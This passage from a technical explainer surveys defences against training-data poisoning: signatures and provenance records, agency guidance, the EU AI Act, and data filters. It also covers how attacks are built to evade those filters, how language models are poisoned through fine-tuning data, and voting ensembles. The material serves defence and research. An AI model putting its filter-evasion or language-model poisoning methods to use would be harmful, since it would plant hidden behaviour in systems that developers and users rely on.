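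A signature helps only if the publisher stores the private key separately from the account. If the publishing system automatically signs everything the account uploads, a thief with the token gets a valid signature too. The developer also needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the dataset's page, where the thief could replace it. The agencies encourage using certificate authorities, organisations that confirm who owns each key.

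An old signature remains valid, so a thief could also restore an earlier version with known errors. A pinned identifier would catch this substitution, which a signature check alone would miss.

### Recording each transformation

Developers usually change a dataset before training on it, for example by removing duplicates or adding their own alerts. After the first change, the file no longer matches the publisher's hash or signature. The developer therefore has to record each step, as in this invented example with shortened hashes.

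| Step | Input | Program | Output | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | – | – | 7c1e | Publisher |
| Remove duplicates | 7c1e | Deduplication script, version 4 | a90b | Engineer A |
| Add company alerts | a90b and 51fd | Merge script, version 2 | e337 | Engineer B |

If the hash of the training table does not match the recorded hash, e337, somebody changed the table after the last recorded step. If the scripts always produce the same output from the same input, another engineer can rerun them and compare the hash of the result with that of the table. A different hash would show that the recorded scripts and inputs did not produce the table, perhaps because somebody added rows. A hash-chained log can protect the record from undetected changes.

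The NSA guidance similarly calls for the publisher to sign the original data, whoever revises it to sign the revision, and the developer to save each lasting change as a new entry in an append-only database. If that database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, including its datasets, their versions and suppliers, and any base model. It cannot detect poison, but if a publisher announces that one version of a dataset was poisoned, a company that keeps bills of materials can quickly find which of its models used that version.

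### A valid signature on poisoned labels

Suppose a labelling firm is preparing a table of 50,000 security alerts for sale. An attacker steals one labeller's account and changes 200 labels from "malicious" to "benign". A week later, the firm exports the table, hashes it and signs the hash. A customer then runs every check:

| Check | What it confirms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version | This is the release the customer ordered | Pass |
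| Hash | The file has not changed since the firm hashed it | Pass |
| Signature | The firm's key signed that hash | Pass |
| Transformation record | Each recorded step started from the previous step's output | Pass |

All four results are correct, and the customer's model still trains on 200 false labels. The checks would have caught an attacker who changed the file after the firm signed it, but this attacker changed the labels earlier. The NSA guidance similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, cannot show on their own that content is true, though they help establish where it came from.

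The customer could have an independent expert relabel a random sample. With 200 false labels in 50,000, a sample of 500 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. Recognising a false label as part of an attack is harder, because experts also disagree honestly. The two engineers who labelled SIR-Bench disagreed on about 8% of cases, and at that rate the sample would contain around 40 honest disagreements and only about two planted labels. If the firm also records which account set each label, the customer can check whether one account set an unusual share of the disputed ones.

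The signature becomes useful once somebody finds the poison. It ties the firm to this exact file, so the firm cannot easily blame a later change. Other customers can also use it to check whether they received the same file.

### The May 2025 guidance

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance on securing AI data on 22 May 2025. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advisory and is meant mainly for government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

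Besides signing their data, dataset suppliers should publish a hash for every item they list and periodically download the items again to check for changes. If an item has changed in any way, they should remove it from the list or flag it for review. When they publish a dataset, they should also certify, as far as they can, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material.

The agencies ask users to inspect a dataset before accepting it, sign it on arrival, and discard any item that fails its hash check. For the image dataset CC3M, that last rule would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online, mostly because of harmless changes. Users should also consider requiring suppliers to certify that their systems are free of *known* compromised data. The labelling firm in the example could honestly sign such a certificate, because it did not know about the stolen account.

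For data crawled from the web, which has no trusted publisher, the agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but a network like Pravda, with about 150 sites, might satisfy the rule. Organisations that lack the resources for proper checks should avoid web-crawled data until better safeguards exist.

Two pieces of the NSA guidance fit poorly with the experiments. The agencies write that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from ordinary drift and abrupt ones from an attack. An operator who followed this rule could easily overlook a Boiling Frog attack, and a backdoor may cause no visible change. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poison, but in the gibberish experiment far more clean data did not stop the backdoor.

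### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, makes protection against poisoning a legal duty, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components.

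Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not require hashes, signatures or any other particular method. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which leaves a lot to the company's judgment. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the providers of high-risk systems should take these measures, so a company that trains such a system on a poisoned public dataset cannot leave the problem entirely to the publisher.

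Another paragraph of the Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to an AI triage system that trains on its own verdicts, if the Act classes it as high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

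The EU also commissioned technical standards. A company that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so companies had no finished EU standard for protecting training data.

### Signing and bills of materials in practice

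Hashes are probably the most common of these protections, but some of the large image datasets that Carlini and colleagues discuss have none, and many download scripts do not check hashes even when they exist. Signed datasets appear to be much rarer, although reliable counts are hard to find. After the July breach, Hugging Face said it had verified that its own software packages were clean, but for public datasets it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. If the datasets' publishers had signed them with keys stored outside Hugging Face, users could have checked their copies without relying on the company's investigation.

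Formats for bills of materials already exist. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main standards for listing software components, can also describe datasets and models. Filling in the list is harder, because many datasets combine earlier ones whose sources nobody recorded. A complete list for a web-scale dataset would include billions of web pages. A developer can at least list the archive, its version and the filters used. This would identify the models affected by a bad snapshot, but not those affected by a single bad page.

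## Attacks designed to pass data filters

Even after signed alerts pass every provenance check, a customer can still search the data itself for poison. A data filter scores each row by how unusual it looks and deletes the highest-scoring rows before training. Filters catch many careless attacks, but an attacker who knows roughly how they work can build poisoned rows that receive ordinary scores.

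### How filters score a row

In the table, x is a row's features written as a list of numbers, and μ is the average of all rows with the same label. This average is μ₀ for benign rows and μ₁ for malicious rows.

| Filter | Score | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class centre | ‖x − μ‖ | The row is far from the average of its class |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ₁ − μ₀) · (x − μ) | The row is far from average along the line between the two classes |
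| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest row | The row is isolated |
| Training loss | Error on the row of a model trained on the whole table | The model cannot fit the row's label |
| Singular values (SVD) | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | The table's main directions of variation, V, cannot reproduce the row |
| Reject on negative impact (RONI) | A(T) − A(T + row) | Adding the row to trusted data T lowers the accuracy A of a model trained on it |

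The SVD score is the same kind of residual that the Abilene detector calculated with PCA. RONI is the only filter here that needs trusted data. It also trains a new model for every row. Because it tests rows one at a time, it could miss rows that are harmful only in combination.

### The spam-filter attacks

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested whether one set of poisoned rows could get past all of these filters except RONI. They posted the study in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2021. Their attacker adds rows equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trains a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. If C is the clean data and P the poisoned rows, the attacker's problem is:

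choose P to maximise the test error of θ̂,

where θ̂ is the model that best fits C and P together, P has 3% as many rows as C, and every row in P scores below the filter's threshold.

This is hard to solve directly because every change to a poisoned row also changes the model. The researchers' fastest attack first chooses a bad model, called the decoy, by training on the clean data plus some test messages with flipped labels. It then calculates which poisoned rows would lead the defender's training towards the decoy. On the spam data, this attack took 27 seconds, while one that adjusted the rows step by step needed 286 minutes to reach 17% error.

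The attacker also places the poisoned rows close together. In the intrusion dataset, a single flow with a reply gap of 77.7 seconds might be far from every other row. If the attacker adds six near-copies of it, each has five neighbours at almost no distance, so the nearest-neighbour filter classes them all as normal. Grouping also helps against the filters based on training loss and SVD scores. A model is more likely to fit a label that many similar rows share, which lowers their training loss, and a tight group can pull the main directions of variation towards itself, which lowers the SVD score.

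Koh and colleagues proved that, in their setting, grouping does not limit the attacker if the region that a filter accepts is fixed and has no dents or holes. Copies of two rows, one per class, can then produce any model the attacker could otherwise achieve. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ. Grouping does not get rows past the centre and slab filters, because 3% of the rows can hardly move a class average. To pass those filters, the attacker keeps each row within the permitted distance.

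The main test used the Enron emails, where a spam filter trained on clean data misclassified 3.0% of messages. The next table shows the error rate, in percent, after poisoning and filtering.

| Attack | Attacker knows the test messages | Attacker knows only the training messages |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step adjustment | 18.3 | 10.9 |
| Decoy, working backwards | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| Decoy, adding rows that the current model fits badly | 23.7 | 19.0 |

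On IMDB film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The filters did work against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Without grouping and a related refinement, the step-by-step attack never raised the error above 11% against the loss or SVD filter.

These were linear models trained mostly on word counts, and the attacks did less damage on two image datasets. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the defender's training method. When the defender used a different method, the loss filter prevented much of the harm. The spam filter's owner would also notice the damage. The backdoor in flow data needed about a three-thousandth of this share of poisoned data, and its damage would go unnoticed.

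### Newer models and filters

Later work supports the main finding for other kinds of model. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes poison that gets past defences for models that predict a number instead of a class, without the attacker knowing which defence is in use. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tests six defences against working Windows programs that exploit differences between antivirus software and learned detectors. The defences included sphere and slab filters, a loss filter and spectral signatures, and each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Some defences helped individual detectors, but none consistently stopped the attack.

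The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* also concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. It cites Koh and colleagues' study as support, so it is not independent confirmation.

Filters for image data designed for neural networks have similar trouble. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared several on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. In one test, the attacker slightly altered 500 photos, without changing their labels, so that the trained network would misclassify one chosen photo. The table shows averages over 20 trials.

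| Filter | Poisoned photos found | Photos deleted in total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% |
| Deep k-NN, which compares labels between neighbours | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift, which ranks photos by how clean they seem | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC, which drops photos that become isolated during training | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |

EPIC deleted two-fifths of the dataset but found only an eighth of the poisoned photos. Deep k-NN left 461 poisoned photos in the data, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. The network's accuracy also fell, from 95% to 90%, which is a large drop for the loss of 225 photos. Something other than the filter, perhaps a difference in how the researchers retrained the network, may have weakened the attack. The number of poisoned photos found is therefore a better measure of these filters than the attack's success rate.

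### Filters for language-model data

Text filters can easily find crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on fine-tuning data in which the poisoned examples contained the unusual word "BadMagick", and both removed all the poisoned examples. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a clean dataset, and the other used the language model GPT-5.1-mini to look for suspicious themes.

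The researchers then built poisoned data with no such marker. They instructed a teacher model, Google's Gemma 3, to be brief and to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary prompts from a set of 52,000. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. One of the remaining answers described an API as "A software intermediary." Student models trained on these answers still tended to name the chosen subject when asked for their favourites.

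The next table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1 mini named the exact subject after training on data that had gone through each defence. Student models trained on clean answers scored close to zero.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a random 10% of answers | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequencies, tuned to this attack | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
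| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| AI judge that knows the attack and the subject | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |

Draganov and colleagues call the effects of the judge and of paraphrasing marginal. That fits their results for the larger GPT-4.1, but in this table paraphrasing at least halved the attack's success for three of the four subjects. Still, no defence reliably stopped the attack.

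The word-frequency filters and AI judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, partly because the attackers had already run a GPT-5.1-mini judge on every answer three times and discarded anything it flagged. Koh's attackers also screened their data in advance, keeping their rows below the filter's threshold. A defender might do better with a judge the attacker had not used, though the researchers' other filters did not find the poison either.

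The attacker also needs to control much of the dataset. In the main tests, every answer was poisoned, so the answers left after a filter removed 6% were all still poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers, whereas the gibberish backdoor depended on the number. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The supplier of a complete fine-tuning dataset could use this attack, but someone who can add only a few hundred rows to a large one probably could not.

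### Why filters need outside information

Suppose a table of alerts contains 100 connections to the same unfamiliar server, 60 labelled benign and 40 malicious. The attacker could have planted either group, and the table alone cannot show which. A filter with no other information has to assume that poison is rare or looks strange. Koh's attacks used poison that looked ordinary, and poison was not rare in the main *Phantom Transfer* datasets.

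The missing information can come from knowledge of the attack, such as the word "BadMagick", or from rows that someone has verified, but verification is difficult. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of clean-label poisons. They also cite tests of five defences that rely on trusted data, all of which failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. For one defence, one bad image among 100 made the filter worse than random selection. A defender with a very large trusted set could train on that alone.

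Their own filter, SAGE, needs only 22 verified photos, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. It compares every other photo with these and deletes those that resemble the poisoned pair more than the clean ones. In the test above, it deleted only 897 photos, including 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. It did less well against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time.

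SAGE requires the defender to have already found two examples of the attack. This is realistic after an incident, when investigators have confirmed a few poisoned rows and want to find the others, but it does not help a developer who does not yet suspect anything. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could try to make the poisoned photos less alike, which is the opposite of grouping them to defeat a nearest-neighbour filter.

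### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Koh and colleagues. It proves that effectively poisoning a dataset makes the attack detectable, however much computing power the attacker has.

The test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data. For a given input, each model produces a set of plausible labels, which are those with a p-value above a threshold ε. A label's p-value is the share of known examples that fit the model at least as badly as the input would with that label. For a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it, the clean model's set might contain only "stop" and the poisoned model's only "speed limit". The test would flag this input because the two sets share no labels.

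With two independent clean datasets, such a disagreement is unusual. Each set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so both contain it with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)²

For ε = 0.05 this is about 90%, so the sets fail to overlap at most 10% of the time. The theorem means that an effective attack causes disagreements that would be rare if both datasets were clean.

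Much of this follows from the definition of "effective". An attack counts as effective on an input if the clean model confidently rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model accepts only that label, so the sets of labels the two models accept can never overlap. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible labels and exchangeable clean data, meaning that the order of the rows carries no information. The defender needs clean data to use the test, and Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much is enough.

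The theorem covers only changes to existing rows, so it excludes attacks that add rows, as Koh's did. It also excludes time series and models that predict numbers, so it does not apply to Abilene's traffic or the water plant's sensor readings. It does not cover free text from a language model either, because such text has no short list of possible labels. The two studies are compatible because they concern different attacks and assume the defender has different information.

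In experiments on photos and road signs, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the test missed 2.2% of patched images in both datasets and wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean ones. With 0.01% poisoned, it missed 27% of patched road signs, and the patch still fooled the model 88% of the time. So an attack can work in practice without fully meeting the theorem's definition.

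These tests used new images that carried the patch. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to run the test on suspect training rows or on live inputs. The comparison is only as reliable as the clean data it uses, as with the distilled copy of an intrusion detector.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Another approach limits the damage from any poison that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k groups, trains a separate model on each, and uses the label that gets the most votes. A hash of each row determines its group, so adding or deleting one row changes only one model. The method requires no trusted data.

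If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change until the attacker has added or deleted more than

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

rows. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models classify an alert, 41 vote "malicious" and 9 vote "benign", and ties count as benign. The formula gives (41 − 9 − 1) / 2 = 15.5, so the verdict is safe against 15 added rows. Even if each row reversed one model's vote, the result would be 26 to 24. A sixteenth could make it 25 to 25, and the alert would pass as benign. Altering an existing row counts as two changes, because the old version is removed from one group and the new version may be added to another. The verdict is therefore safe against only seven altered rows.

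The guarantee takes a lot of computation. The table shows how many changes the vote tolerated for at least half of the test images, and how long it took to train all the models on a single graphics processor.

| Dataset | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy on clean data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
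| Road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 2.2 hours |
| Road signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 5 hours |

Adding more models to the vote can make it withstand more poisoned examples, but each model then trains on less data. With 1,000 models, each trains on about 50 photos. Han's undefended network, which had a different design, reached about 95% accuracy on the same photos.

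This defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can learn general features from all the photos without their labels and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's version tolerated 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89% accurate. It would suit a SOC that trusts its logs but worries about a stolen analyst account.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each row in several models to strengthen the guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the models' internals to measure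 their worst-case resistance to wrong labels, instead of assuming that one bad row is enough to reverse a model's vote. There may be limited room for improvement, because voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true.

A vote of k models, each trained on a separate part of the data, cannot guarantee safety against more than k/2 changes. The malware tests in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* included a vote of only five models, which can withstand at most two poisoned files, so its poor result is little evidence about larger votes. A developer would need at least 501 models to withstand the 250 poisoned documents used in the gibberish experiment. If the 260 billion tokens used to train that experiment's largest model were split among 501 models, each would get about half a billion. Voting also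 fails when the attacker can alter most rows slightly, as on Abilene, because every part of the data then contains poison.

Voting is more practical in fine-tuning, since each model starts from the same trained base. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of agents calling tools into 500 groups, fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each, and had the models vote. For a typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote choose a particular wrong tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model. But running the 500 models in turn on one processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy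 to 54% and the minimum number of changes an attacker would typically need to 163.

In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences to make models mention a chosen company or topic, then split the data among 20 models. Nearly every model's share must have contained far more poison than the guarantee allows. The vote still reduced the attack's success in every case they tested, in the worst case from 49% to 6%. This shows that voting can help beyond its proven limit, but the attack was not designed to defeat a vote.
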